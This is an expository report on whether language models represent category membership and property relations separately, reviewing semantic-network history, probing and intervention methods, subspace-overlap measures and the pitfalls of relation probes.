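# How language models represent category and property relations, and whether the two can be told apart

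## Categories, properties and the vectors inside a language model

"A robin is a bird" places a concept under a broader category, a relation this report calls taxonomic superordination. "A robin has wings" ascribes a property to the concept, while "a red robin is a robin" uses a property to narrow the concept to some robins. Describing a concept and narrowing it are both forms of property qualification.

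Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to predict the next word, must process all of these sentences. They do so by computing with vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands of numbers long. Researchers have asked how these vectors encode categories and properties, and whether a model distinguishes the two relations or represents "is a bird" as just another property of robins.

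The labels "category relation" and "property relation" are not standard. Linguists call the broader word of a taxonomic pair the hypernym and the narrower one the hyponym, so "bird" is a hypernym of "robin". Researchers who study properties use the terms "attribute", "modification" and, when a property passes from a category to its members, "property inheritance".

Whether a model represents "animal" separately from "furry" is a question about two concepts. It is easily confused with the question of whether the model represents two relations, "is a kind of" and "has the property", separately. A model could have a distinct vector for every category and every property and still not represent the difference between belonging to a category and having a property.

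### How the relations behave

The usual test for superordination is a sentence frame. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) defines x as a hyponym of y if native speakers accept "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation is asymmetric, since robins are a kind of bird but birds are not a kind of robin. It is also transitive, so because robins are a kind of bird and birds are a kind of animal, robins are a kind of animal. In set notation, robins ⊂ birds ⊂ animals.

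Property inheritance follows from the same inclusion. If every bird has wings and every robin is a bird, then every robin has wings. But everyday statements about categories allow exceptions. People say that birds fly even though penguins don't, so a usable hierarchy has to treat an inherited property as a default that an exception lower down can override.

A concept's properties are different from the categories above it. Robins have wings, but a robin is not a kind of wing, and what is true of wings (for example, that they are limbs) need not be true of robins. However, having wings also defines a set, the set of winged things, and robins belong to it just as they belong to the set of birds. Set inclusion alone therefore cannot distinguish a category from a property.

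Miller and colleagues find some of the difference between categories and properties in how people use the words. People mention "small" when asked about canaries, but when asked to list small things, they are unlikely to group canaries with ponies and closets. "Small" also depends on a noun for its standard of comparison, because a canary is small for a bird, whereas "bird" needs no such standard.

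Narrowing differs because it creates a new concept below the old one. The set of red robins is robins ∩ red things, a subset of the robins. So "a red robin is a robin" is a taxonomic sentence, even though its lower term was formed using a property, and red robins inherit wings as other robins do. (Some adjectives don't work this way; a fake gun is not a gun.) Narrowing complicates any comparison between the two relations, because properties can be used to create new taxonomic pairs. An experimenter who compares "robin, bird" with "red robin, robin" has two taxonomic pairs, but only the second has a lower term formed using a property.

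The part-whole relation, which linguists call meronymy or holonymy depending on its direction, overlaps with property qualification. Miller and colleagues sort the features that distinguish a concept into attributes (a canary is small and yellow), parts (it has a beak and wings) and functions (it sings and flies). Under that scheme, "a robin has wings" both describes the robin and names one of its parts.

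Parts also form hierarchies, such as finger, hand, arm and body. The part relation is asymmetric, but it is not always transitive. A door has a handle and a house has a door, yet it sounds odd to say that the house has a handle. A branch is part of a tree and the tree is part of a forest, but the branch is not part of the forest. Miller and colleagues report one explanation, which is that "part of" covers several relations, including component to object and member to collection, and the inference fails when a chain mixes them.

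Parts also don't reliably inherit the properties of the whole. For example, a canary sings, but its beak doesn't. However, subcategories do inherit parts from the categories above them. A canary has a beak because birds have beaks, and someone who reads "It was a canary. The beak was injured" makes that inference without noticing.

### From semantic networks to learned vectors

Computer models of memory separated category links from property links as early as the 1960s. Quillian (1969), in *The Teachable Language Comprehender*, described a program that stored every concept in the same format. Each concept had a required pointer to a more general concept, called its "superset", followed by any number of pointers to properties that modified the superset to define the concept. For example, "client" had the superset "person" and the property of employing a professional.

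The format strictly separated supersets from properties, but it did not distinguish describing a thing from narrowing it to a more specific case. To represent Joe Smith when angry, the program could make a new unit with Joe Smith as its superset and add a refining property, just as it had done for "client".

Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins turned this design into a theory of human memory, which they published in 1969. Its network had category links, labelled "isa", and property links with labels such as "can", "is" and "has". Collins and Quillian assumed that memory stores a property only once, at the most general level where it holds, so singing is stored with canary, flying with bird and having skin with animal. To confirm that a canary has skin, a person would have to follow two isa links from canary to animal and find the property there. Of these three properties, people should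 therefore be fastest to confirm that a canary can sing and slowest to confirm that it has skin.

The early results fit the theory. According to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, each extra level added about 75 milliseconds, and the delay was about the same for sentences about categories and sentences about properties. The theory predicts equal delays because both kinds of sentence require moving up the hierarchy in the same way. The results therefore support a hierarchy but provide little evidence about whether the mind treats the two kinds of link differently.

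Later findings fit the theory less well. People confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "an ostrich is a bird", although both are one link from "bird" in the network. They also confirm "a chicken is an animal" faster than "a chicken is a bird", the reverse of the predicted order.

In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic describe the main rival account, in which memory stores no hierarchy. Each concept is a collection of features, and a person decides that an Airedale is an animal by checking whether Airedales have the few features common to animals. To test the two accounts without interference from familiar words, they taught volunteers invented hierarchies. Volunteers took longer to answer about categories further apart in the hierarchy in only one of their four experiments, where they had learned the hierarchy as pairs of made-up category names. The researchers concluded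 that people can store a hierarchy and reason through it, but avoid doing so when possible.

The 1993 WordNet papers interpret the earlier anomalies differently. They argue that the hierarchy is real and that reaction times measure something else, perhaps how people use words rather than what the words mean. The dispute is directly relevant to language models because, on the feature account, superordination follows from shared properties and needs no separate link.

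Around 1990, David Rumelhart built a neural network that learned facts like Quillian's without storing any links. It had one input unit for each of eight living things, including canary, salmon, oak and rose, and one for each of the relations ISA, IS, CAN and HAS. When "canary" and "CAN" were on, the correct output was "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". After each example, a learning procedure slightly adjusted the connection strengths to reduce the error.

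A small pool of units sat between the eight items and the rest of the network, and the vector of activity across this pool represented the item. Early in training, the vectors were all alike. Training first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species, so that the distances between vectors reflected the taxonomy.

Rumelhart also tested inheritance. He added a sparrow and trained the network only on the facts that it is a bird, an animal and a living thing, changing only the connections from the new sparrow unit into the pool. The network then produced "grow", "move" and "fly" for the sparrow under CAN, and "skin", "wings" and "feathers" under HAS. It produced these properties because the sparrow's pattern had come to resemble those of the robin and the canary, which share them.

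In Rumelhart's network, a concept is a pattern of activity in the pool, and the pattern stays the same whichever relation accompanies it. Each relation has its own unit because Rumelhart built the network that way. A language model has no built-in relation units. It receives text, in which "is a" and "has" are words like any others, so if it represents the relations separately, it must have learned to do so during training.

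### Inside a transformer

The transformer, the design behind current language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by using information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation.

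In models that generate text from left to right, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "red robin", the activation at "robin" can therefore reflect that the bird is red, but the activation at "red" is unaffected by the word "robin".

To choose the next token, the model compares its last activation with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. This fixed vector is the token's unembedding. If h is the last activation and u(v) the unembedding of token v, the score of v is the inner product u(v)·h, and the model turns scores into probabilities by the rule

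P(v) = exp(u(v)·h) / Σ exp(u(w)·h),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. After "a robin is a", a model that gives "bird" a high probability has arrived at an activation whose inner product with the unembedding of "bird" is large.

Systems older than the transformer, such as word2vec, learn a single fixed vector for each word, called a static word embedding, from the words that occur near it in text. The bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball therefore share a vector. Unembeddings are also fixed, so studying them shows how a model represents words outside any sentence. Activations also reflect the words that came before.

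Researchers can investigate what an activation contains by training a probe, a small classifier or regression, on it. For example, a researcher might collect a model's activations for a thousand nouns, label each noun as an animal or not, fit a classifier to most of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier succeeds on the held-out nouns, the label can be read from the activations, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

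Most studies take their category labels from WordNet, a database of English word senses that George Miller and others at Princeton began building in 1985. Its basic entry is a set of synonyms that together identify one sense. For example, {board, plank} is one meaning of "board" and {board, committee} is another. Pointers connect the senses. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, counted more than 118,000 word forms, 90,000 senses and 116,000 pointers.

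In WordNet, the main pointer between nouns runs from a sense to its hypernym, a more general sense. Other pointers link parts to wholes, members to groups, and materials to the things made from them. Many of the levels are technical. WordNet placed pony, horse, equid, odd-toed ungulate, herbivore, mammal and vertebrate between Shetland pony and animal, so the number of steps between two words is a poor guide to how far apart ordinary speakers would judge them to be.

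WordNet's designers planned pointers from nouns to adjectives and verbs, which would have recorded that a canary is yellow and that it sings, but as of 1993 the lexicographers had coded none of them. A researcher could therefore take category pairs such as canary and bird from the database, but not property pairs such as canary and yellow.

For properties, researchers instead use lists written by volunteers. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), a set of test sentences about concepts and their properties, is based on a collection in which 123 people listed properties for 638 everyday concepts. People leave out properties that seem too obvious to mention. For example, "can breathe" was listed for only 6 of 152 animals. The test sentences use a version with such gaps filled by hand, which covers 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

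Misra and colleagues see a problem with probes, which better lists do not solve. In their data, being an animal, being able to breathe and being able to grow always occur together. A probe for any one of them would give the same result as a probe for the others, even if the model's knowledge of the three differed widely. So a researcher who finds "animal" in an activation may have found "breathes" instead, and cannot tell which by using a probe on these nouns.

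An intervention goes further than a probe, because it changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" "Daxable" is an invented word, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answer from its training text.

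Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for a subspace of the activations, meaning all the vectors one can build from a few chosen directions. It replaces the part of an activation that lies in this subspace with the corresponding part from a different question, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the answer then flips between "yes" and "no" as expected from the replacement, the contents of the subspace affect the model's answer, which a successful probe could not have established.

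## What it means for two relations to be separable

Suppose that a model has one direction for "bird", one for "winged" and one for "red", all at right angles, and that its activation at "robin" in "red robin" is the sum of these three vectors. A probe could detect any of the concepts without interference from the other two, but nothing in the sum shows that "bird" is a category and that "winged" and "red" are properties.

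For a model to represent the category relation separately from the property relation, its representations of "a robin is a bird" and "an oak is a tree" must share something that its representations of "a robin has wings" and "an oak has leaves" lack. Evidence for this shared element has to come from many pairs with different words, because a direction that separates birds from everything else is evidence about only one category.

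### Four senses of "separable"

Even when the claim is about relations, "separable" can mean at least four things:

1. The pairs are distinguishable. A classifier that receives the vectors of two words can tell category pairs (robin, bird) from property pairs (robin, red).
2. The relations occupy separate subspaces. A concept's activation holds its categories along different directions from its properties.
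3. The relations have separate maps. The model works out the category with different operations, or different components, from those that work out the property.
4. The relations allow independent change. An intervention can alter a concept's category and leave its properties alone, or alter a property and leave the category alone.

A model can meet any of the first three conditions and fail the next one on the list.

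A classifier can tell category pairs from property pairs without using the relation between the words. "Bird" and "tree" are nouns and "red" and "tall" are adjectives, so it can sort the pairs by the part of speech of the second word and ignore the first. It would label "robin, tree" a category pair as readily as "robin, bird". Using only nouns doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a model's activations for animals had a single direction for both "is a bird" and "has wings". The words "bird" and "wing" would still have different vectors, so a classifier could tell "robin, bird" from "robin, wing" even though the robin's activation represented both facts along the same direction.

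Comparing subspaces requires a measure of how far they coincide. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, use this one:

overlap(A, B) = (1/r) · ||V_Aᵀ V_B||_F²

The r columns of V_A are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span subspace A, and V_B is built the same way for subspace B. Each entry of V_Aᵀ V_B is the inner product of a column of V_A with a column of V_B, which is the cosine of the angle between them because both have length 1. The notation ‖·‖_F² means the sum of the squares of all the entries. Dividing by r gives an overlap between 0, when every direction in A is perpendicular to every direction in B, and 1, when A and B are the same subspace. If each subspace is a line, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the lines.

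For example, the floor of a room extends along x and y, and one wall extends along x and z. Of the four inner products between these directions, the one between x and x is 1 and the others are 0, so the overlap is 1/2. It is above zero because the two planes share the line where they meet.

Comparing individual columns would be misleading because different sets of columns can describe the same subspace, just as any two perpendicular directions on the floor describe the same floor. Rotating the columns within their subspace changes each column but not the overlap. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) gives this reason for applying the formula to changes in a model's weights.

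An overlap also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/d. For planes in a room that is 2/3, so the floor and a wall overlap less than chance even though they share a line. The activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and Sakata and colleagues kept 160 directions for it, so the chance level is about 0.04. An overlap of 0.2 would be five times chance, even though the number is small. Sakata and colleagues compared the category subspaces of different domains, such as places and organisms, but the same formula would work for a category subspace and a property subspace.

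Two relations can share the same map even if their directions have zero overlap. One matrix can turn the category direction into a vector that favours "bird" as the next word and the property direction into one that favours "wings". The final step of a language model works this way, since it compares the whole activation with every unembedding, whatever the activation contains.

Maps fitted separately for different relations may still do the same thing. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. For each of 79 relations R in the model GPT-J, they fitted a map f_R(v) = W_R·v + b_R, which takes the vector v of a subject, such as an occupation, to a prediction of the object, such as the gender people associate with it. They then applied each map to the subjects of all the other relations.

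Several maps were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were each right about 65% of the time, whichever of the three kinds of subject they were applied to. The maps for the colour of a fruit's inside and outside also did about as well when swapped, though both were only 30% accurate to begin with. Christ and colleagues conclude that such maps extract broad properties like gender or country rather than particular relations.

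Swapping the maps is less informative for categories and properties. A category map should turn "robin" into "bird" and a colour map should turn it into "red", so swapping them will produce wrong answers. Those errors would show that the maps extract different information, but they would also occur if "kind" were just another property, like colour.

Even if two relations have separate maps, it may not be possible to change one answer without changing the other. One map might produce "bird" from a coordinate of the activation while another produces "wings" from the same coordinate, so any intervention on that coordinate would change both answers.

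### Changing one thing and sparing the rest

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether one attribute of a city, person, verb, object or occupation can be changed without changing the others. They ran Llama2-7B on a prompt about Paris and replaced part of the activation at "Paris" with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part encodes only the continent, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

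The test yields two scores. Cause is the share of trials in which the targeted attribute takes the new value, and Iso (for "isolation") is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. A researcher needs both, because an intervention that does nothing has a perfect Iso score. One method's intervention on the size of unfamiliar objects left the other attributes unchanged in 95% of trials but changed the size in only 3%.

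The best method was a version of distributed alignment search, the subspace-swapping technique that Rodriguez and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues trained this version to do well on both scores. It could separate a city's language from its continent but not from its country. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble separating language from country.

The physical objects in the test are more relevant here because their attributes were biological category (such as plant or animal), colour, size and texture. The table gives the best method's scores.

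| Attribute changed | Cause, familiar objects in new prompts | Iso, familiar objects in new prompts | Cause, new objects | Iso, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 73% | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Colour | 62% | 83% | 20% | 87% |

For objects it was trained on, the method could usually change the category without changing the properties, or change the colour without changing the rest. It was much less reliable on new objects, especially for colour. These results are evidence that Llama2-7B represents category and colour partly separately. They are weaker evidence that it separates the category and property relations, because colour, size and texture each had their own subspace, and Huang and colleagues did not look for a subspace shared by properties in general.

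Perfect isolation would also be wrong for some properties. If an intervention makes a model classify robins as fish, the model should stop predicting that they have feathers. Such a change in a property may be a sound inference from the new category, so testing whether the two change independently is fair only for properties that the category doesn't imply, such as colour.

### When a category and a property nearly coincide

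Real categories and properties go together, and this can make a clean representation look tangled. Imagine that a model stores two facts about every animal on two perpendicular axes. The category coordinate c is +1 for birds and −1 for other animals, and the property coordinate p is +1 for animals that fly and −1 for those that don't. Among 100 animals, the two agree in 90 cases:

| | Bird (c = +1) | Not a bird (c = −1) |
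|---|---|---|
| Flies (p = +1) | 45, such as robins | 5, such as bats |
| Doesn't fly (p = −1) | 5, such as penguins | 45, such as trout |

A common way to estimate the direction for "bird" is to subtract the average activation of the other animals from the average activation of the birds. All the birds have c = +1, and their average p is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, because one in ten doesn't fly. The birds therefore average (1, 0.8), and by the same reasoning the other animals average (−1, −0.8). The difference is (2, 1.6), which points along (1, 0.8). For "flies", the same calculation gives the direction (0.8, 1).

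The cosine of the angle between these estimates is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) / (1² + 0.8²) = 1.6 / 1.64 ≈ 0.98.

The estimated directions are about 13 degrees apart, while the axes the model uses are 90 degrees apart. The subspace formula gives the estimated directions an overlap of 0.95. A researcher who saw only these estimates would conclude that the model barely distinguishes being a bird from flying. The error comes from the mix of animals, and a milder correlation also causes it. If c and p agreed in 70 of 100 cases, the cosine between the estimated directions would still be 0.69.

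An intervention that uses the estimated difference has the same error. A robin is at (1, 1). Moving it by −2 along the true category axis takes it to (−1, 1), the position of a bat, which changes only its category. Subtracting the estimated difference, (2, 1.6), takes it to (−1, −0.6), so the robin stops being a bird and also stops flying. This intervention fails the test of independent change, even though the model would pass if the true axis were used.

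The same thing happens in networks that process images. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for beards and neckties in photographs of celebrities, where both appear mostly on men. Adding the "necktie" direction to an image could also add a moustache. They then penalised estimated directions that were not at right angles to each other, which made the directions almost perfectly orthogonal. The new directions still separated images with a concept from images without it nearly as well as before.

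In the bird example, the penalty would push the estimates back towards the true axes because those axes are perpendicular by construction. If a model's axes were not perpendicular, the penalty would push the estimates away from them. Right angles imposed by the penalty are therefore not evidence of how the model arranges its concepts.

Penguins and bats can show whether a probe detects birds or animals that fly, because penguins are birds that can't fly and bats fly but aren't birds. Suppose a probe meant to detect birds relies entirely on whether an animal can fly. On a test set of 90 ordinary animals and ten such exceptions, it would be right about all the ordinary animals and wrong about all the exceptions, for an accuracy of 90%. Testing it on more robins and trout would never expose the mistake. Reporting only average accuracy can also hide it, since exceptions are rare in most lists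 of concepts.

Without exceptions, the problem has no solution. Every animal would be at either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so a probe that gives c a weight of 1 and p a weight of 0 would score each animal the same as a probe with weights 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5. More data would only add copies of the same two points. Misra and colleagues encountered this case with the category "animal" and the property "can breathe". To solve the problem, a researcher would have to create exceptions, perhaps by describing an imaginary animal that doesn't breathe.

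### Encoded and used

Even a probe that picks out the right coordinate shows only that the activation encodes the information, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether the model uses the information by deleting it and checking whether the model gets worse at its task.

They trained a linear classifier to detect a property in the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any damage to an activation might worsen the model's performance.

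Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. When BERT could see the words, it identified them correctly about 94% of the time. Deleting broad part-of-speech information (no, verb and so on) cut this to 62%, while deleting random directions cut it only to 90%. Deleting information about where phrases begin and end raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points, even though probes had detected phrase boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. When the words were hidden and BERT had to predict them from context, deleting phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

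They suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries at an earlier stage and still carries the information at the end. So the result applies to only one point in the network, and information that isn't used there may have been used earlier.

*Amnesic Probing* warns that deleting a property can also remove properties correlated with it. In the bird example, a robin and a trout start 2.83 units apart, and removing the estimated "bird" direction leaves them 0.31 apart, so most of the difference in flight has gone too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original deletion procedure with two newer ones and found it the least precise. In two of three cases, deleting random directions harmed the model's performance more than deleting the targeted ones. This weakens the claim that a model uses a property if deleting it harms performance.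 It weakens the phrase-boundary result less, because deletion did almost no harm there.

The gap between encoding and use also appears with categories. Sakata and colleagues used directions for categories of organisms to read the correct category from Qwen3 14B's activations, and succeeded 80% of the time. When they shifted activations along the same directions to replace one category with another, the model favoured the new category only 12% of the time. Either the model hardly uses those directions when it names a category, or the method found directions that only correlate with the ones the model uses.

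A model could encode the two relations in separate subspaces, with pairs that can be told apart, and still never use the difference between a category and a property when it produces text.

### What separate coding could look like

In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Geoffrey Hinton (2021) sketched a vector that keeps two kinds of hierarchy separate. The vector is part of GLOM, a vision system he had imagined but not built.

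In GLOM, every location in an image has a vector with one section for each level of the part-whole hierarchy. At one location in a photograph, the sections might represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. Hinton also wanted vectors to represent kinds, so he imagined components ordered from general to specific. All mammals would have similar values on the general components, and Indian and African elephants would differ only on quite specific ones.

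The two schemes have to share one vector, and some concepts belong to both. A hooked beak is a part of a bird, and having one also defines a type of bird. Hinton's solution is to divide the vector into sections for the part-whole levels, then divide each section into subsections for levels of kind. "Hooked" could then go among the specific components of the beak's section, and "hawk" among those of the whole bird's section.

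A language model may represent the two relations in perpendicular subspaces rather than in separate sections of a vector. If each relation had its own section, rotating the whole vector would mix the components but keep the relations in perpendicular subspaces, so researchers look for subspaces.

The sections have zero overlap, but changing one soon changes others. At every step, GLOM updates each section partly from predictions that networks make from the sections above and below it. If someone overwrote the beak's section with one for a duck's bill, the next update would start to change the section for the whole bird.

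Properties such as flight have no section of their own in this design. The network answers that birds fly because the components shared by all birds have learned connections that produce that answer. It answers that penguins don't fly because their more specific components have stronger connections that override the general ones. Hinton's vector separates kinds from parts, but many of a concept's properties are effects of the components that encode its kind.

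## How probes detect category relations, and how they mislead

Hinton designed his system, so he could assign each relation its own section of the vector. A researcher studying a trained language model has to infer the relations from its activations, usually with a relation probe. This probe takes the activations of two words, such as "robin" and "bird", and predicts whether the second is a hypernym of the first. An ordinary probe takes only one word's activation and is used to detect a concept such as "animal".

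### Building a relation probe

The first step is to choose word pairs, usually from WordNet. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compares six relations with a probe of this kind. Because WordNet links senses rather than words, the paper takes its words from SemCor, a set of 352 articles in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word. It has only 3,571 hypernym pairs when counted by sense, but many of the words recur in the articles, so these pairs yield 769,979 pairs of occurrences. For contrast, the paper samples 500,000 pairs that WordNet doesn't link by any relation.

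Next, the researcher runs the sentences through the model and records the activation at each chosen word. If the model splits a word into several tokens, Cao and colleagues average the tokens' activations. They use the model's final layer, while other researchers probe every layer and report the best one.

The researcher then combines the two activations into one input for a classifier, trains the classifier on some of the pairs, and tests it on the rest. How the activations are combined limits what the probe can detect. The split between training and test pairs determines whether the probe can succeed without detecting a relation.

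### Three ways to combine two vectors

Most early studies of hypernymy used concatenation, which joins the two vectors end to end, so that two lists of 4,096 numbers become one list of 8,192. If x is the vector of the narrower word and y that of the broader one, a linear classifier computes

s(x, y) = a·x + b·y + c

and accepts the pair if the score is above zero. The term a·x measures how much the first word resembles a typical narrower word, and b·y how much the second resembles a typical broader word. No term depends on both words together. As a result, for any two pairs,

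s(banana, fruit) + s(dog, animal) = s(banana, animal) + s(dog, fruit),

because both sides add up the same terms. If the classifier accepts the two true pairs, the left side is above zero, so at least one of the false pairs on the right must also score above zero. More training data can't fix this.

The second method subtracts one vector from the other and computes w·(y − x) + c. This is the same score with a = −w and b = w, so the equation above still holds. The method can detect whether broader words lie further along a fixed direction w, as they would if the model had an axis for generality, but not whether a broad word is the right one for a given narrow word. For example, "animal" is more general than "banana", but a banana isn't an animal.

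Cao and colleagues use a bilinear score instead:

z_r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v.

Here e_w and e_v are the vectors of the first and second word, and W_r is a matrix of learned weights for relation r. The score multiplies components of one vector by components of the other, so it can depend on how the words match. Suppose "banana" and "fruit" have the vector (1, 0), "dog" and "animal" have the vector (0, 1), and W_r is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The true pairs then score 1 and the mismatched pairs score 0. No linear classifier on the concatenated vectors, or on the difference between them, could separate the true pairs from the mismatched ones.

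Writing the score as (W_rᵀ e_w)·e_v makes its geometry clearer. The matrix turns the first word into a direction, and the probe measures how far the second word lies along it. For "banana" the direction should point towards "fruit", and for "dog" towards "animal". Each first word therefore has its own hyperplane, a flat boundary at right angles to its direction. If the probe works, the word's hypernyms lie on one side of this boundary. Each relation has its own matrix and therefore its own set of boundaries. The score can also distinguish a pair from its reverse if W_r is not symmetric.

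This flexibility makes a good score harder to interpret. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, W_r has about 16.8 million weights, compared with 8,192 for a linear classifier on concatenated vectors. A bilinear probe can also ignore the first word. If all activations have a similar component along some direction m, the matrix W_r = m bᵀ gives roughly the same score as b·e_v alone. So a bilinear probe is able to detect a relation, but its training doesn't force it to. (Some researchers avoid training a matrix and derive one from the model's own computation.)

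### When probes learn words instead of relations

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, showed how well a classifier can perform without learning the relation between two words. They used static word vectors built from Wikipedia and five sets of word pairs. Some sets contained only category pairs as positive examples, while others included broader kinds of inference.

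Levy and colleagues first gave a classifier only the identity of the second word in each pair, with no information about its meaning or about the first word. On BLESS, a set of 14,547 noun pairs, this classifier had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of accepted pairs that are true with the share of true pairs that are accepted. Adding word vectors did not improve the score. If most training pairs that end in "animal" are true, a classifier can succeed by accepting any test pair that ends in "animal", which they called lexical memorisation.

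To prevent it, they divided the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both training and test pairs. They had to discard about half of each dataset, because many pairs had one word on each side of the divide. The best F1 on BLESS fell to 0.67, and a classifier that received only the second word's vector still reached 0.64. On four of the five datasets, this classifier came within five points of the best result.

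Levy and colleagues also recombined the words of true pairs to make false ones, such as "banana, animal". Across all the datasets and classifiers, the classifiers accepted these mismatched pairs at about 0.935 times the rate for true pairs. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers not modeling the interaction between the two words in a pair. Methods that included this interaction lowered the ratio to 0.618 but improved overall performance only slightly.

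The classifiers had learned to recognise typical category words, including ones not in the training pairs. They could do this because word vectors record which words tend to appear near a given word. People write "animals such as dogs" and "dogs and other animals", so category words often have "such" after them and "other" before them. Those neighbouring words are evidence that "animal" names a category, but they don't show whether dogs belong to it.

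A classifier can take the same shortcut with properties and parts. In one of the datasets, 77% of the true pairs were not category pairs, and many linked a thing to a quality (coat, warmth) or a component (chair, legs). Levy and colleagues suggest that neighbouring words such as "of" and "their" help to identify qualities and components. So a classifier that separates category pairs from property pairs may also be ignoring the first word in each pair.

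Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in BERT in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. They used 576 narrower words from nine categories, including bird, vehicle and tool, and made the false pairs hard by choosing wrong categories similar in kind to the right ones. For example, they might pair "skyscraper" with "vehicle", since buildings and vehicles are both objects. Their probe was a small neural network that received both activations, their difference and their component-by-component product. The product allowed it to compare the two words.

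A version of the probe that received only the hypernym did no better than guessing, so recognizing typical category words was not enough to find the answer. The full probe was right 92.8% of the time when the narrower words were new but their categories had appeared in training. When both words were new, it was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Static word embeddings did about as well, at 58.2%.

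A likely explanation is that the probe learned what BERT's activations look like for birds, for vehicles, and so on, and used the second word to choose which of these descriptions to apply. It would then need both words to answer, even though it had learned only individual categories and not the general "is a kind of" relation. The low score on new categories is weaker evidence about BERT itself, because there were only nine categories, and a probe tested on an unseen one had at most eight others from which to learn what category relations have in common.

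Ravichander and colleagues also found that BERT's answers depended heavily on wording. Given sentences to complete like "A robin is a ...", BERT ranked the right category first among the nine categories for 67.5% of the words. It did so in both the singular and the plural for only 36.6% of the words. In one plural sentence, it completed "cars are" with "trees".

These results concern word vectors from 2015 and a model from 2018, so they are not a guide to what current models represent. The lesson about testing still applies, and Cao and colleagues follow it by keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the train-test split, so that a probe trained on "leg" is never tested on "legs".

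### Recovering the shape of the taxonomy

Yes-or-no answers about pairs give little idea of the taxonomy's shape. A structural probe tries to recover that shape by predicting how many links separate two words and how far each word lies below the top. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the method in 2019 for the grammatical trees of sentences. For two activations h_i and h_j, one probe learns a matrix B such that

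‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ the number of links between the words,

and another learns a matrix such that ‖B h_i‖² ≈ the word's depth.

Squared distances suit trees because they can equal the number of links between two nodes. Suppose the links from robin to bird and from bird to animal are steps of length 1 at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, robin and animal are then √2 apart, so the squared distance between them is 2, the number of links.

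The distance probe starts from a difference, but squaring it introduces the interaction that a linear score on the difference lacks. The expanded formula contains the term −2 h_iᵀ BᵀB h_j, a bilinear score with the matrix BᵀB. This matrix is always symmetric, so distance can't show which of two words is broader. It also can't distinguish a sibling from a grandparent, because in a simple taxonomy "robin" is two links from both "sparrow" and "animal".

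Depth and distance together identify hypernyms in a tree, because y is a direct or indirect hypernym of x exactly when the distance between them equals the depth of x minus the depth of y. Suppose "animal" has depth 0 and "robin" and "sparrow" both have depth 2. The depths of "robin" and "animal" differ by 2, which matches their distance, so "animal" is a hypernym of "robin". The depths of "robin" and "sparrow" differ by 0, which doesn't match their distance, so neither is a hypernym of the other.

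Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, applied both probes to a version of BERT with 1,024-dimensional activations. They split B into a rotation and a separate scaling of each rotated coordinate. B can include a second rotation after the scaling, but they could drop it because it doesn't change any lengths. A coordinate with a scale of zero has no effect on the result, so the number of nonzero scales is the number of dimensions the probe needs.

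The depth probe used 19 dimensions, and the distance probe used 263. The rank correlation between predicted and true values (1 when the two orderings agree, 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.88 for depth and about 0.81 for distance. When Limisiewicz and Mareček penalised the distance probe for using many dimensions, it used 92 with a correlation of 0.79, or 52 with a correlation of 0.74. About twenty dimensions of BERT are therefore enough to predict a word's level in the hierarchy, but not to locate it among the branches.

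Limisiewicz and Mareček then trained probes for WordNet and for grammar with one shared rotation, to compare the coordinates each used. In layers 6 and 16 of BERT's 24, the two kinds of probe had no coordinates in common, which is evidence that the two kinds of structure occupy separate subspaces. The same design could compare categories with properties, but they compared categories only with grammar and word position.

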